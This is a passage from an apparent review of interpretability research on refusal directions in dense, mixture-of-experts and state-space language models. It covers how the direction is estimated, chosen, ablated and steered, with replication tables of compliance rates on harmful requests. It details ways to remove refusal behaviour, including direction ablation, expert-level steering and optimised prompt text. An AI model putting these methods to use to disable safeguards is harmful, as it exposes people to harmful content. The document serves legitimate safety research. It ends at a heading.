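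To separate them, Zhao and colleagues added a question after each request, asking whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the permitted answers. Qwen2 normally answered "No" for harmless requests. Adding the harmfulness direction pushed it towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No". This is good evidence that the directions do different things, but weaker evidence about what the refusal direction represents. "No" answers the question here and doesn't decline anything, so the refusal direction may partly just promote negative words.

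Two studies can therefore use the term "refusal direction" for different vectors. Leung says he read activations at the final instruction token. If that token is the last one in the user's text, his direction may be closer to harmfulness than the 2024 study's direction is. A replication can avoid this ambiguity by estimating a direction at each of the two positions in every model and comparing directions only when they come from the same position.

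### Checking that the estimate is stable

How the software groups prompts can also affect the estimate. To process several prompts together, it adds filler tokens to the shorter ones until all have the same length. If it adds them at the end, the last token of a short prompt is filler, and the researcher reads the wrong activation. Adding them at the start keeps the right token last, but the extra tokens and shifted positions can still change that token's activation slightly.

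The Qwen-1.8B-Chat reproduction compared refusal directions computed from batched prompts with those computed from prompts run one at a time. Their cosine similarity was typically above 0.95, with a small dip around layers 7 to 10. Layer 15, which gave the best direction, is outside the dip. The directions from prompts run one at a time performed slightly but consistently better in the ablation test.

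A similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, which is small but not negligible. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.995 between estimates of Llama-3-8B's refusal direction that differed only in random seed. The similarity stayed at 0.94 or above when the number or phrasing of the prompts and templates changed. The *AnchorRep* figures are only a rough guide because they come from another model and a different extraction recipe, but they suggest that batching can matter more than the seed. Using the same batching for every model avoids this possible source of variation.

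Checking that a direction is stable matters most when steering has no effect. The online post *Same recipe, different curves* describes an attempt to make Mistral-7B write more or less formally, in which no steering strength had much effect. When the researcher estimated the formality direction again from different subsets of the data, the new estimates had similarities of −0.81, −0.29 and 0.69 with each other. The direction was noise, because it reversed from one estimate to another. A sentiment direction from the same model had a similarity of 0.95 between estimates and steered the model successfully. Before reporting that a model has no refusal direction, a researcher should check that different subsets of the data give similar estimates.

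### Choosing the layer and position

The researcher must now choose one direction from the candidates for every layer and position. Arditi and colleagues compare them using a refusal metric based on the opening words of the model's answer. They choose the direction whose removal lowers the metric most on harmful prompts, provided that adding it makes the model refuse harmless prompts and removing it hardly changes the model's predictions on harmless prompts. They also exclude the last fifth of the layers, where removing a direction might only block a word such as "I".

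This rule needs a list of opening words for each model family. Qwen's list covers "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and Gemma's covers "I cannot". The rule would miss refusals that open with other words, and it could count a compliant answer such as "I can do that!" as a refusal because it also starts with "I".

COSMIC selects from activations alone. For each candidate r, it adds r on harmless prompts and checks whether the activations come to resemble those on harmful prompts, then removes r on harmful prompts and checks the reverse:

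score(r) = cos(harmless with r added, harmful) + cos(harmful with r removed, harmless)

Each term is a mean activation, taken from the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless prompts differ most. The method selects the highest-scoring candidate that passes filters similar to those of the 2024 study.

The two rules often pick similar directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, both rules chose the last token at layer 15. In Llama-3-8B, the phrase rule chose the fifth token from the end at layer 12, and COSMIC chose the last token at layer 11. Siu and colleagues found that COSMIC's directions generally performed about as well, but sometimes did worse.

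COSMIC has an advantage when a model's outputs don't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Siu and colleagues used a system prompt to make six models refuse everything during selection, and COSMIC still chose its original layer and position in 10 of 12 cases. However, it could not correct a bad estimate of the direction. When the models also refused everything during estimation, the direction for Qwen2.5-72B became far weaker. After ablation, the model complied with 17% of harmful test prompts, compared with 89% when it had refused everything only during selection.

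A direction can also score high and have little effect on refusal. In Gemma-2-27B, the phrase rule found no acceptable direction, while COSMIC selected a direction from layer 0 that had almost no effect on refusal. COSMIC also sorts its prompts by harmfulness, so it cannot by itself distinguish a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction. It is safest to apply both rules in every model and test both directions where the rules disagree.

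Raj converts each layer number to a fraction of the model's depth, ℓ/(L − 1), where ℓ is the layer number, counted from zero, and L is the number of layers. Siu and colleagues point out that the output of layer 14 is the same activation as the input of layer 15, so two papers can give the same direction different layer numbers.

### Relative steering strength

Activations in some models are many times longer, as vectors, than in others, so adding a vector of a given length can be a large change in one model and a trivial one in another. Relative strength corrects for this:

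relative strength = length of the added vector / typical length of the activations at that layer

Suppose the typical activation has length 50 in model A and 400 in model B. A vector of length 10 has a relative strength of 10/50 = 0.2 in A, but only 10/400 = 0.025 in B. A researcher who used length 10 in both models might see refusals in A and none in B, and conclude that B works differently. To match the relative strength of 0.2, the vector in B needs a length of 0.2 × 400 = 80. A vector of that length in A would have a relative strength of 80/50 = 1.6 and would probably wreck the output.

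*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) shows how raw strengths can mislead. Wu and colleagues steered Qwen3 models of several sizes towards concepts such as Paris. With raw strengths and a fixed layer, larger models seemed easier to steer. But the ratio of the raw vector to the activations ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 across the models, with no clear relation to size. When they used relative strengths and chose the layer and strength on separate data, steering worked at every size and the trend was no longer significant. Correcting the layer choice or the way of scoring the effect also removed the trend, so the units were not the only cause.

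A relative strength of 1 is usually far too high. In the vision-language model that *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) examines, activations had lengths of about 244 to 391, while the difference-in-means vectors had lengths of 33 to 59, roughly a seventh as long. Adding a vector as long as the activation would push the model well beyond any difference in its data. It therefore helps to report the strength as a multiple of the model's own difference in means, as well as relative to the activation.

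"Typical length" is also more representative in some models than in others. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) finds that activation lengths vary much more from prompt to prompt in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen, so Gemma's average is a poor estimate for many prompts. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids the average by scaling the added vector to the length of each token's activation. Either method works for comparing models if the researcher uses the same one in all of them.

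The same relative strength can have different effects in different models. In the formality experiments, the best strength for Qwen2.5-7B was about 0.055. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect kept growing until the text broke down, and the highest usable strength was 0.197. Each result comes from a single vector, but together they are reason enough to compare models over a range of strengths. Ablation avoids this problem because it removes whatever component is present, so there is no strength to set.

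### Control directions

Random vectors are the basic control for steering, but they can do damage themselves. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that random vectors of matched length damaged Gemma-3-12B's ability to grade text but never came close to the effect of the real vectors. A study needs several random vectors, since any one could be unusually weak or strong.

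Raj adds two stricter controls. One applies the method to the original prompts with shuffled labels, which shows what it produces when the labels carry no information. The other changes the model's predictions on unrelated text as much as the real direction does. The real directions had substantially larger effects than any of these controls.

Ablation needs a different control because it uses only a vector's direction, so matching the length of a random vector makes no difference. In a residual stream with 4,096 entries, a random direction typically accounts for about 1/64 of an activation's length, so removing it changes almost nothing. Leung's unchanged refusal rate after removing a random direction is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. A harder test would remove a direction that the model uses heavily for something else, such as the difference in means between two harmless topics.

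### Scoring the answers

Arditi and colleagues score each answer twice. They search it for phrases such as "I'm sorry" to detect refusals, and they use Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognise harmful content, to classify it as safe or unsafe. The two scores can conflict. After ablation, Llama-3 70B responded to a request for proof that the Earth is flat by explaining that it is round, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. Qwen 72B opened one answer with a refusal and then gave harmful content.

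Broken text creates a larger error. A phrase list counts nonsense as refusal if it repeats "I cannot" and as compliance if it contains no refusal phrase. The formality experiments checked for broken text by measuring repetition and perplexity, which is how improbable the text is under the unsteered model. In Mistral, the largest apparent effect came from degenerate, repetitive output.

The researcher should therefore report broken answers as a separate category and keep them in the total. If 100 harmful prompts give 30 refusals, 40 compliant answers and 30 broken ones, the refusal rate is 30%, but the model complied with only 40% of the requests. The maximum answer length also has to be the same for every model, and long enough for models that reason first to finish their answers.

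Two judges from different model families are less likely to make the same mistakes. Zhao and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 recognised only 17.8% of the persuasive harmful prompts that had got past Qwen2. They tested it on prompts, but a judge of answers could have similar gaps. It might also classify refusals in its own family's style more accurately than other refusals.

Human annotators also disagree. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares automatic detectors with human labels on XSTest, a set of prompts for measuring excessive refusal. Its annotators agreed on only 401 of 450 answers. A replication should check a sample of each model's answers by hand and report the refusal rate from each judge. If the judges' rates differ by ten percentage points, a five-point difference between two models is weak evidence that the models differ.

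## What has replicated across dense transformer families

Since 2024, researchers have repeated the refusal tests on newer dense transformers, mostly from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In most of these models, removing or adding a single direction still changes how often the model refuses. The evidence is less consistent on whether other directions have the same effect, whether one direction covers every kind of refusal, and which layers matter most.

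### Whether a causal direction exists

The broadest peer-reviewed replication is in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (ICML 2025). Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues applied the 2024 method to seven chat models, using 1,184 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones. They then removed the resulting direction while the models answered harmful requests from JailbreakBench. An automatic judge, StrongREJECT, scored how far the answers complied.

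| Model | Compliance with no intervention | Compliance with the direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.5% | 78.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.3% | 79.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.4% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.4% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.1% | 69.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4.9% | 76.2% |

Adding the direction also made all seven models refuse harmless instructions. Removing it changed scores on three general benchmarks by less than 3 percentage points, but lowered scores by 3 to 8 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

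The effect was smallest in Qwen2.5 1.5B, the model in which Leung saw refusals fall from 100% to zero. The two results are compatible because Leung counted refusals, while StrongREJECT gives a high score only to answers with harmful content. The two studies also used different prompts.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) repeated the removal test on Llama-3.1-8B in their preprint *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%, while refusal of harmless ones stayed at 0%. The second rate could not have fallen, so it isn't evidence that the intervention did no damage. Maskey and colleagues also treat every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, which would include broken text.

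The preprint *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* provides a better check for side effects. Removing the direction made the model less likely to refuse open-ended questions about hazardous topics, but hardly changed its probability of picking the correct letter in multiple-choice versions. General damage to the model would probably have affected both.

Another preprint, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, extends the removal test to OLMo-3-7B, from a family that the 2024 study did not cover. Removing the direction lowered refusals from 25% to zero, while the model's score for moral judgement barely changed (0.73 with the direction and 0.75 without it). The low starting rate makes this a weaker test than those on Llama or Gemma.

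These replications are only partly independent, because several test Llama-3.1-8B and most draw their prompts from the same few collections, such as AdvBench, JailbreakBench and Alpaca. Their agreement is good evidence about those models on those prompts, but weaker evidence about dense transformers in general.

### Different kinds of refusal

The 2024 study estimated its direction from harmful requests, but models also decline requests that are incomplete, require abilities the model lacks, or assume that the model has a human body. The preprint *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* covers 11 categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B-Chat. For each category, the researchers estimated a direction from 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 harmless ones. The directions in Gemma typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, and some pairs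 were nearly at right angles. Directions for safety and content-policy refusals resembled each other more than they resembled those for incomplete or impossible requests.

The researchers then steered each model along each direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. Steering along nearly every direction raised the refusal rate to at least 85% in both groups. In Llama, for example, the direction for requests to assist with crime raised both rates to 100%, while the direction for questions with no definite answer raised them to 97% and 93%. The category mainly affected the wording of the refusals. Directions from requests that treat the model as human made it stress that it is not human, while directions from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

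This similarity is partly a result of the chosen steering strength. The researchers looked for a strength that made the model refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts, and at refusal rates that high, all effective directions look alike. At lower strengths, the directions from non-safety categories raised refusal somewhat more gradually. The direction for incomplete requests was an exception. Steering along it gave refusal rates of 50% and 47% in Qwen, about the same as with no steering, and only 65% and 70% in Llama.

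The directions' effects differed more when they were removed. On a pool of refused prompts from all 11 categories, removing one category's direction reversed between 0% and 73.5% of refusals. Removing a direction estimated from a mixture of all the categories reversed 87.1% in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama and 81.1% in Gemma. Removing a single direction can therefore reverse most refusals of many kinds, provided it is estimated from varied prompts.

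Some single-category results are surprisingly weak. In Gemma-2-9B, the general safety direction reversed only 1.8% of refusals, whereas Wollschläger and colleagues raised compliance to 79.1% by removing a direction from the same model. The test prompts differed, since the mixed pool includes refusals unrelated to safety. Directions estimated from only 32 prompts may also capture much that is specific to the topics of those prompts. Repeating the test with more prompts per category would show whether the small sample explains the weak results.

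The researchers looked for a common source using sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Gemma and Llama, the only two models with suitable autoencoders, the categories shared a core set of features, while other features were specific to a style or topic. Steering with the refusal features increased refusal, while steering with random sets of features had much weaker effects. A shared core would explain how directions that are far from parallel can have nearly the same effect on behaviour.

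Over-refusal, in which a model declines a legitimate request because it looks dangerous, may be harder to capture with one direction. Maskey and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B tasks such as translating a sentence that mentions a dangerous act. The average over-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the harmful-refusal direction at layer 17, and the over-refusal direction varied by task. Removing the harmful-refusal direction reduced over-refusal less than it reduced correct refusals. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, by contrast, the over-refusal direction reversed more refusals in Qwen than any other single-category direction, but only 4% of refusals in Gemma. How the two kinds of refusal are related may therefore depend on the model.

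Models also refuse some questions because they don't know the answer. The preprint *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* compares these refusals with safety refusals in six models, using 213 matched sets of four prompts. At every layer, activations on the two kinds of refused prompt were less similar to each other than activations on their matched controls were to each other. So if the two kinds of refusal share a direction, the prompts' shared template is unlikely to be the reason.

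### Concept cones and independent directions

Wollschläger and colleagues also searched for refusal directions without subtracting averages. They optimised a vector so that adding it caused refusals and removing it prevented them, with as little effect as possible on ordinary answers. They then looked for whole regions in which every vector has these effects. They call such a region a concept cone. It contains every vector of the form

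r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the basis vectors b₁ to bₙ are at right angles to one another, no λ is negative and at least one is positive. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane in which neither entry is negative. If it is a refusal cone, then (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and everything between them must all pass both causal tests. The definition excludes negative multiples because they could work against refusal.

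To test each cone, the team drew 256 vectors from it and measured compliance after removing each one. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. As the number of dimensions grew, the weakest vectors in each cone had less effect, especially in the smaller Qwen2.5 models. In Gemma 2 2B, adding dimensions beyond four brought no further gain. The number of dimensions therefore depends partly on how weak an effect a researcher is willing to count.

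A cone does not by itself show that there are several mechanisms, even though its basis vectors are at right angles. Removing one vector leaves the part of the activation along the other unchanged at that point, but later layers compute from the altered residual stream and may write less of the other vector. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this effect in both directions. They therefore introduced a stricter condition called representational independence. Two directions a and b meet it if, at every layer,

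cos(x, b) = cos(x with a removed, b)

cos(x, a) = cos(x with b removed, a)

where x is the model's activation on a given prompt. In other words, removing either direction does not change how strongly the other one appears anywhere in the model.

With this condition built into the search, the team still found several directions that affected refusal. Removing them raised compliance more than removing random vectors did, although each additional direction tended to have a smaller effect than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of these directions together worked better than removing one, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not bring a similar improvement. This suggests that the independent directions contribute separately to refusal.

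A threshold could explain how removing one direction can stop most refusals even if several independent ones contribute. Suppose three directions each contribute 1 on a harmful prompt, and the model refuses when the total is above 2.5. The total of 3 leads to a refusal, but removing any one direction lowers it to 2, and the model answers. Each direction would then pass the removal test without being the whole mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues did not test this explanation.

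A vector found by optimisation might also disrupt refusal without playing any part in the model's normal behaviour. To check this, the team optimised text to suppress one of the independent directions when added to harmful prompts. With that text, Gemma 2 2B complied 36% of the time, about as often as when the team removed the direction itself. Prompts can therefore affect this direction, although the text was highly artificial.

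Another limitation is that the example answers for the search came from models steered with the difference-in-means direction, so all the new vectors were optimised towards behaviour that direction produces. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that using the same target answers throughout may have prevented them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

The cones and the category directions rule out a unique refusal direction. One direction can still control refusal, as the 2024 work found and Wollschläger and colleagues confirmed in the same models, but the difference-in-means direction is one of many that work.

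### Small models in which one direction was not enough

A dense chat model in which no single direction has a large effect would challenge the 2024 finding more strongly. An informal web page, *Refusal Structure Across Models*, compares seven small chat models by the highest compliance that removing any one direction produced. It reports that no single direction had a large effect in two of them and that a third was intermediate.

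| Model | Highest compliance | One direction enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | about 96% | Yes |
| Qwen-1.8B | about 90% | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | about 90% | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 80% | Yes |
| Phi-3-mini | about 39% | Partly |
| Llama-3.2-1B | about 21% | No |
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 15% | No |

The page suggests that refusal in the two Llama 3.2 models is spread over several directions, perhaps because of their size or training. Size alone cannot explain the difference, because one direction was enough in Qwen and Gemma models of similar size. In Llama-3.2-1B, the estimated direction also did not stabilize across layers.

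The direction could change because refusal is spread out or because the estimates are noisy. The page includes no random-vector control and no check that different sets of prompts give the same direction, so both explanations remain possible. According to the page, removing several directions together still left some refusals, so the multi-direction account is also incomplete. Llama 3.2 is the best candidate for an exception to the 2024 finding, but someone needs to repeat the test with these controls.

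### Nonlinear structure in six models

Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) argue in their preprint *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* that refusal is not linear. They studied two models each from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2 and Bloom families, collecting activations on harmful and harmless prompts and reducing them to a few dimensions with three methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) is linear and keeps the directions in which the data vary most, while t-SNE and UMAP are nonlinear and are designed to keep neighbouring points together. The researchers then scored how well the harmful and harmless prompts separated, from 0 for complete overlap to about −1 for very clear separation.

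The best scores ranged from −0.40 to −0.51 with PCA and from −0.65 to −0.89 with UMAP. The layer with the clearest separation also differed between families. With PCA, it was the 1st of 24 and the 4th of 28 in the Qwen2 models, the 5th of 24 and the 6th of 30 in the Bloom models, and the 12th of 16 and the 24th of 28 in the Llama models.

These scores are weak evidence that refusal is nonlinear. PCA keeps only the few directions along which activations vary most, so it can drop a direction that perfectly separates harmful from harmless prompts. UMAP and t-SNE tend to produce compact clusters, which improves this kind of score. Training a linear and a nonlinear classifier on the original activations and testing both on new prompts would be a fairer comparison.

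The study also didn't remove or add any direction, so it tests separability, not causation. Good separation in the first few layers may mostly reflect vocabulary. Maskey and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish over-refusals from correct refusals in Llama-3.1-8B, and it was highly accurate from the first layer. They suspected it was picking up differences in wording between their datasets. The early peaks in Qwen2 could have the same explanation.

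### Where the direction lies

Several groups have located the most effective or most discriminating direction in Llama-3.1-8B at fairly close layers. *Refusal Structure Across Models* puts it at layer 9 of 32, and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* puts it at layer 11. Maskey and colleagues found peaks at layers 11 and 17 and used layer 11. An informal replication selected layer 12, as Arditi and colleagues had for Llama-3 8B. The groups used different prompts and selection rules, so a shared procedure is unlikely to explain the agreement.

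The groups agree less about how much the choice between neighbouring layers matters. In *Refusal Structure Across Models*, compliance was 80% with the direction from layer 9, 34% with layer 10, 57% with layer 11 and 30% with layer 12. In the informal replication, removing the layer 12 direction throughout the model gave a success rate of 97%. That experiment used activations from the end-of-turn marker and counted refusals by keyword, so the token position or the scoring might explain the gap.

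The same informal replication also tested whether refusal depends on any one layer. The researcher estimated directions from 297 harmful and 297 harmless prompts, then tested removing them on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Removing the layer 12 direction at every layer succeeded 97% of the time, as did removing each layer's own direction at that layer. Removing each layer's own direction at every layer except 12 succeeded 98% of the time. Adding the layer 12 direction made the model refuse 99 of 100 harmless requests. The researcher concluded that layers mediate refusal redundantly and that no single layer is necessary.

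The results don't fully support that conclusion. Anything layer 12 adds to the residual stream is still there at layer 13, so removing a similar direction there would delete most of it anyway. Leaving out layer 12 alone therefore barely tests whether the model needs it. Leaving out a longer run of layers, or replacing layer 12's output with its output on a harmless prompt, would be more informative. The experiment covered one model, with no random-vector control reported.

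### Whether refusal depends on the model's persona

Even if a model computes a refusal signal, something later in the network may stop it from affecting the answer. Zhong and Li (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B (*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, accepted at an ICML workshop). They estimated a "compliant persona" direction by comparing activations under instructions to be forthcoming and instructions to be evasive. They added this direction at layer 20 and measured refusal on 313 harmful prompts. They then tried to restore refusal by either removing the persona direction or adding the refusal direction.

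| Intervention | Refusal in Llama | Refusal in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Persona added, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |
| Persona added, refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
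| Persona added, refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |

With the persona added, Llama refused less often, but 56.2% of its answers were neither refusals nor harmful, and these were typically incoherent or off topic. On 50 harmless questions, the steered models stayed coherent and never refused.

Zhong and Li conclude that the persona acts as a gate in the later layers, after the model has computed the refusal signal. The 96.8% figure is poor evidence for this, because removing the persona direction at layer 20 mostly undoes the addition made at that same layer. Removal at layers 22 and 24 is a better test, because the added direction has passed through other layers by then. In both models, removal at layer 22 restored refusal to near or above its original level, but removal at layer 24 restored it only partly. By layer 24, the persona may already have changed other parts of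 the activation.

The comparison between adding the refusal direction early and late is also hard to interpret. When Zhong and Li added it early, at layer 14 of Llama, Llama Guard classified 98.1% of the answers as unsafe, but another judge rated them as containing almost no harmful information. The early addition may have disrupted the output in some other way, so its failure to restore refusal is not clear evidence about when the model computes refusal.

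The name "persona" may also make the two directions seem more separate than they are. The evasive instructions told the model to withhold information and sometimes to refuse, so the two sets of instructions differ partly in whether they call for refusal. The cosine similarity between the persona and refusal directions was only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so they are not simply opposites. But Zhong and Li never removed the persona direction from an otherwise unmodified model, so while their results show that adding a persona can block refusal, they don't show that refusal normally depends on one.

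The preprint *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* estimates a persona direction from prompts that wrap a harmful request in a role-play scenario. This direction's cosine similarity with the refusal direction is +0.65 in Llama-3.1-8B and +0.74 in Mistral-7B. Strengthening refusal while suppressing this persona in Mistral lowered the success rate of role-play attacks from 86% to 51%. These positive similarities are compatible with the negative ones that Zhong and Li found, because the direction for playing a character and the direction for answering without reservations come from different comparisons.

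### Results by model family

The table combines these results. "Enough" means that removing one direction stops most refusals of harmful requests.

| Family | Does a direction affect refusal? | Is one direction enough? | Where is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 and 3.1 (8B) | Yes; peer-reviewed evidence for Llama 3, and several preprints and informal tests for 3.1 | Mostly | Layers 9 to 12 of 32 in most tests |
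| Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B) | Weakly, in one informal test | Apparently not | No stable location found in 1B |
| Qwen, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | Yes; peer-reviewed evidence for Qwen2.5 | Mostly, with a weaker effect in Qwen2.5 1.5B | Middle layers, such as 15 of 24 in Qwen-1.8B |
| Gemma and Gemma 2 | Yes, up to 9B; peer-reviewed evidence for Gemma 2 | Yes in 2B and 9B, but estimates from a single refusal category worked poorly in 9B | No consistent layer established |
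| OLMo-3 (7B) | Yes, for removal, in one preprint | Yes, from a low starting rate | Not compared across layers |
| Phi-3-mini | Partly, in one informal test | Apparently not | Not reported |
| Bloom | No causal test | Unknown | Harmful and harmless prompts separate best at layers 5 and 6 with PCA |

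## Mixture-of-experts, state-space and hybrid models

Nearly all of the results above come from dense transformers. Mixture-of-experts, state-space and hybrid models also have a residual stream, so researchers can estimate, add and remove a refusal direction in them too. But different components write to the stream, so the possible hook points differ. One important hook point is the write site, which is a component's output before the model adds it to the stream.

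### How information moves in each architecture

A mixture-of-experts model keeps the transformer's attention component but replaces the MLP in each layer with several alternative ones, called experts. For each token, a router gives every expert a probability p and selects the few with the highest values. The component's output is the weighted sum

y = Σ pₑ · FFNₑ(x)

where x is the token's vector, FFNₑ is expert e and the sum covers only the selected experts. Mixtral 8x7B selects 2 of 8 experts per layer, OLMoE 8 of 64 and GPT-OSS 20B 4 of 32. A refusal signal could therefore be in the attention output, in the experts' outputs or in the router's choice of experts.

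A state-space model has no attention, so its compact state carries the information from earlier tokens. In Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no MLPs either, the update is

h_t = exp(Δ_t A) h_{t−1} + (Δ_t B_t) x_t

y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t

h_t is this internal state, not the residual stream, and y_t is the output that the layer adds to the residual stream. The layer computes Δ_t, B_t and C_t from each token, while A and D stay fixed after training. B_t controls what enters the state, C_t controls what the layer reads out of it, and the step size Δ_t controls how heavily the layer weights the new token relative to the old state. For example, if the state is a single number and A is −1, then with Δ_t = 0.1 the layer keeps exp(−0.1), or about 90%, of the old state and adds 0.1 × B_t x_t, while with Δ_t = 2 it keeps about 14% and adds 2 × B_t x_t.

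RWKV-6 is a recurrent model in which each layer has a time-mix component and a channel-mix component. Both start with token shift, which blends a token's vector with the previous token's vector. In the simplest form, the blend is μx_t + (1 − μ)x_{t−1}, with μ between 0 and 1. The time-mix component then combines the blend with a running state, while the channel-mix component serves a similar function to an MLP.

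Zamba2-7B is a hybrid model made mostly of Mamba components, but 13 of its 81 layers also use attention, and those 13 share two sets of weights.

| Architecture | How information moves between tokens | Write sites | Other places for a refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts (Mixtral) | Attention | Attention output, combined expert output | Single experts' outputs, router's choices |
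| State-space (Falcon-Mamba) | Recurrent state | Layer output | Δ, B, C and the state |
| Token-shift recurrence (RWKV-6) | Blending with the previous token, running state | Time-mix output, channel-mix output | The running state |
| Hybrid (Zamba2) | Recurrent state, and attention in some layers | Mamba output, attention output | As for a state-space model |

### Steering with one expert

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, tested GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE 1B-7B. They ran each model with no system prompt, with a brief instruction to refuse, and with a longer prompt containing safety guidelines. They first estimated a refusal direction from a layer's full output, as in the 2024 study, and subtracted it while the models responded to 100 harmful requests. With steering, the models complied with 66% to 94% of the requests,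 depending on the model and system prompt, compared with 0% to 64% without it. The judge counted incoherent answers separately, so they do not inflate these rates.

The result for GPT-OSS 20B seems to conflict with *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, in which removing a direction from the end of the prompt reversed only 4% of that model's refusals. One possible reason is that subtraction can change an activation more than ablation does. If an activation has a component of 3 along the direction, ablation reduces it to 0, while subtracting a vector of length 5 along the direction reduces it to −2. Subtraction might therefore stop refusals that ablation does not, but stopping a refusal this way is weaker evidence that it depended on the direction.

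Marbut and colleagues then estimated a separate direction from each expert's output and steered with one expert's direction at a time. One expert recovered 78% of the full-layer effect on average when they could choose the layer and token position freely, and 54% when they had to use the location that worked best for the full layer. Using all the experts in a layer gave similar averages, 78% and 61%. The table shows how often the models complied. The rates in the last column are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

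| Model and system prompt | No steering | Full layer | One expert, free location | One expert, full-layer location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, none | 10% | 94% | 73% | 65% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, long safety prompt | 0% | 83% | 28% | 13% |
| Mixtral, none | 46% | 92% | 88% | 45% |
| Mixtral, long safety prompt | 6% | 77% | 72% | 1% |
| OLMoE, none | 64% | 90% | 91% | 87% |
| OLMoE, long safety prompt | 52% | 93% | 75% | 88% |

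The averages of 78% and 54% are ratios of raw compliance rates, so they include requests that the models would have answered without steering. By this measure, an unsteered model would appear to recover about 27% of the effect. Subtracting the unsteered rates gives about 73% with a free location and 45% at the full-layer location. In Mixtral, steering with one expert at the full-layer location did not raise compliance.

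The full layer and its experts differ partly because the full output also includes the vector that entered the experts, which contains the attention output and everything that earlier layers added. A direction estimated from the experts alone therefore misses any refusal signal that bypasses them.

More of the signal may bypass the experts when the system prompt includes an instruction to refuse. At the full-layer location, the expert methods recovered 76% of the effect without a system prompt and about half with one. The drop came mainly from GPT-OSS and Mixtral. Marbut and colleagues suggest that attention handles refusals based on system prompt instructions, while the experts store refusal behaviour from training. This is still a hypothesis because they did not steer the attention output separately.

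The method of estimating the directions also adds uncertainty. A router sends each expert only some of the tokens, so the team forced every expert to process all of them. Some of the directions therefore come from expert outputs that the model would not normally produce.

### Routing and refusal

Marbut and colleagues also tested whether they could use the router's choices to identify the experts that matter for refusal. They counted how often each expert had the highest probability at the last five tokens of 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. A few experts ranked first much more often for one group than for the other. Other researchers have called such experts "safety experts".

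These differences poorly predicted how well each expert's direction suppressed refusal, with correlations ranging from −0.35 to 0.32. Experts with large differences steered better than randomly chosen ones only in GPT-OSS 20B. Even there, the ranking means little, because the four selected experts together receive only 15% of the probability on average, compared with 12.5% if all 32 were equal. With differences this small, rounding could change which expert ranks first.

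Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* that changing the routing can still affect refusal in OLMoE. They trained the model to resist three kinds of jailbreak by updating all its weights, which raised its rate of harmless answers to 99% or 100%. They then made it use the original model's routing during prefill, the pass in which a model processes the prompt before generating its first token. The rate fell to between 54% and 61%. Part of the training's effect therefore came from sending jailbreak prompts to different experts. The mismatch between the old routing and the new weights may also have caused some of the fall, and a control with other unfamiliar routing could measure how much.

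In another version, the team updated only selected experts and then the router. They chose experts that were more active on successful jailbreaks than on the plain, refused versions of the same requests. Restoring the original weights of these experts lowered the rate of harmless answers from 100% to 31%, while restoring the same number of random experts lowered it only to 92%. Most of the random experts had probably not changed during training, which weakens this comparison. Copying only the trained experts into the original model raised the rate from 10% to 74%, which is better evidence that these experts can cause refusals.

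The two studies are compatible, because routing can affect whether a model refuses even if the experts activated more often for harmful prompts are not the ones whose outputs give the best refusal directions. A replication in a mixture-of-experts model should therefore record the routing as well as the residual stream.

### Harmfulness signals in state-space models

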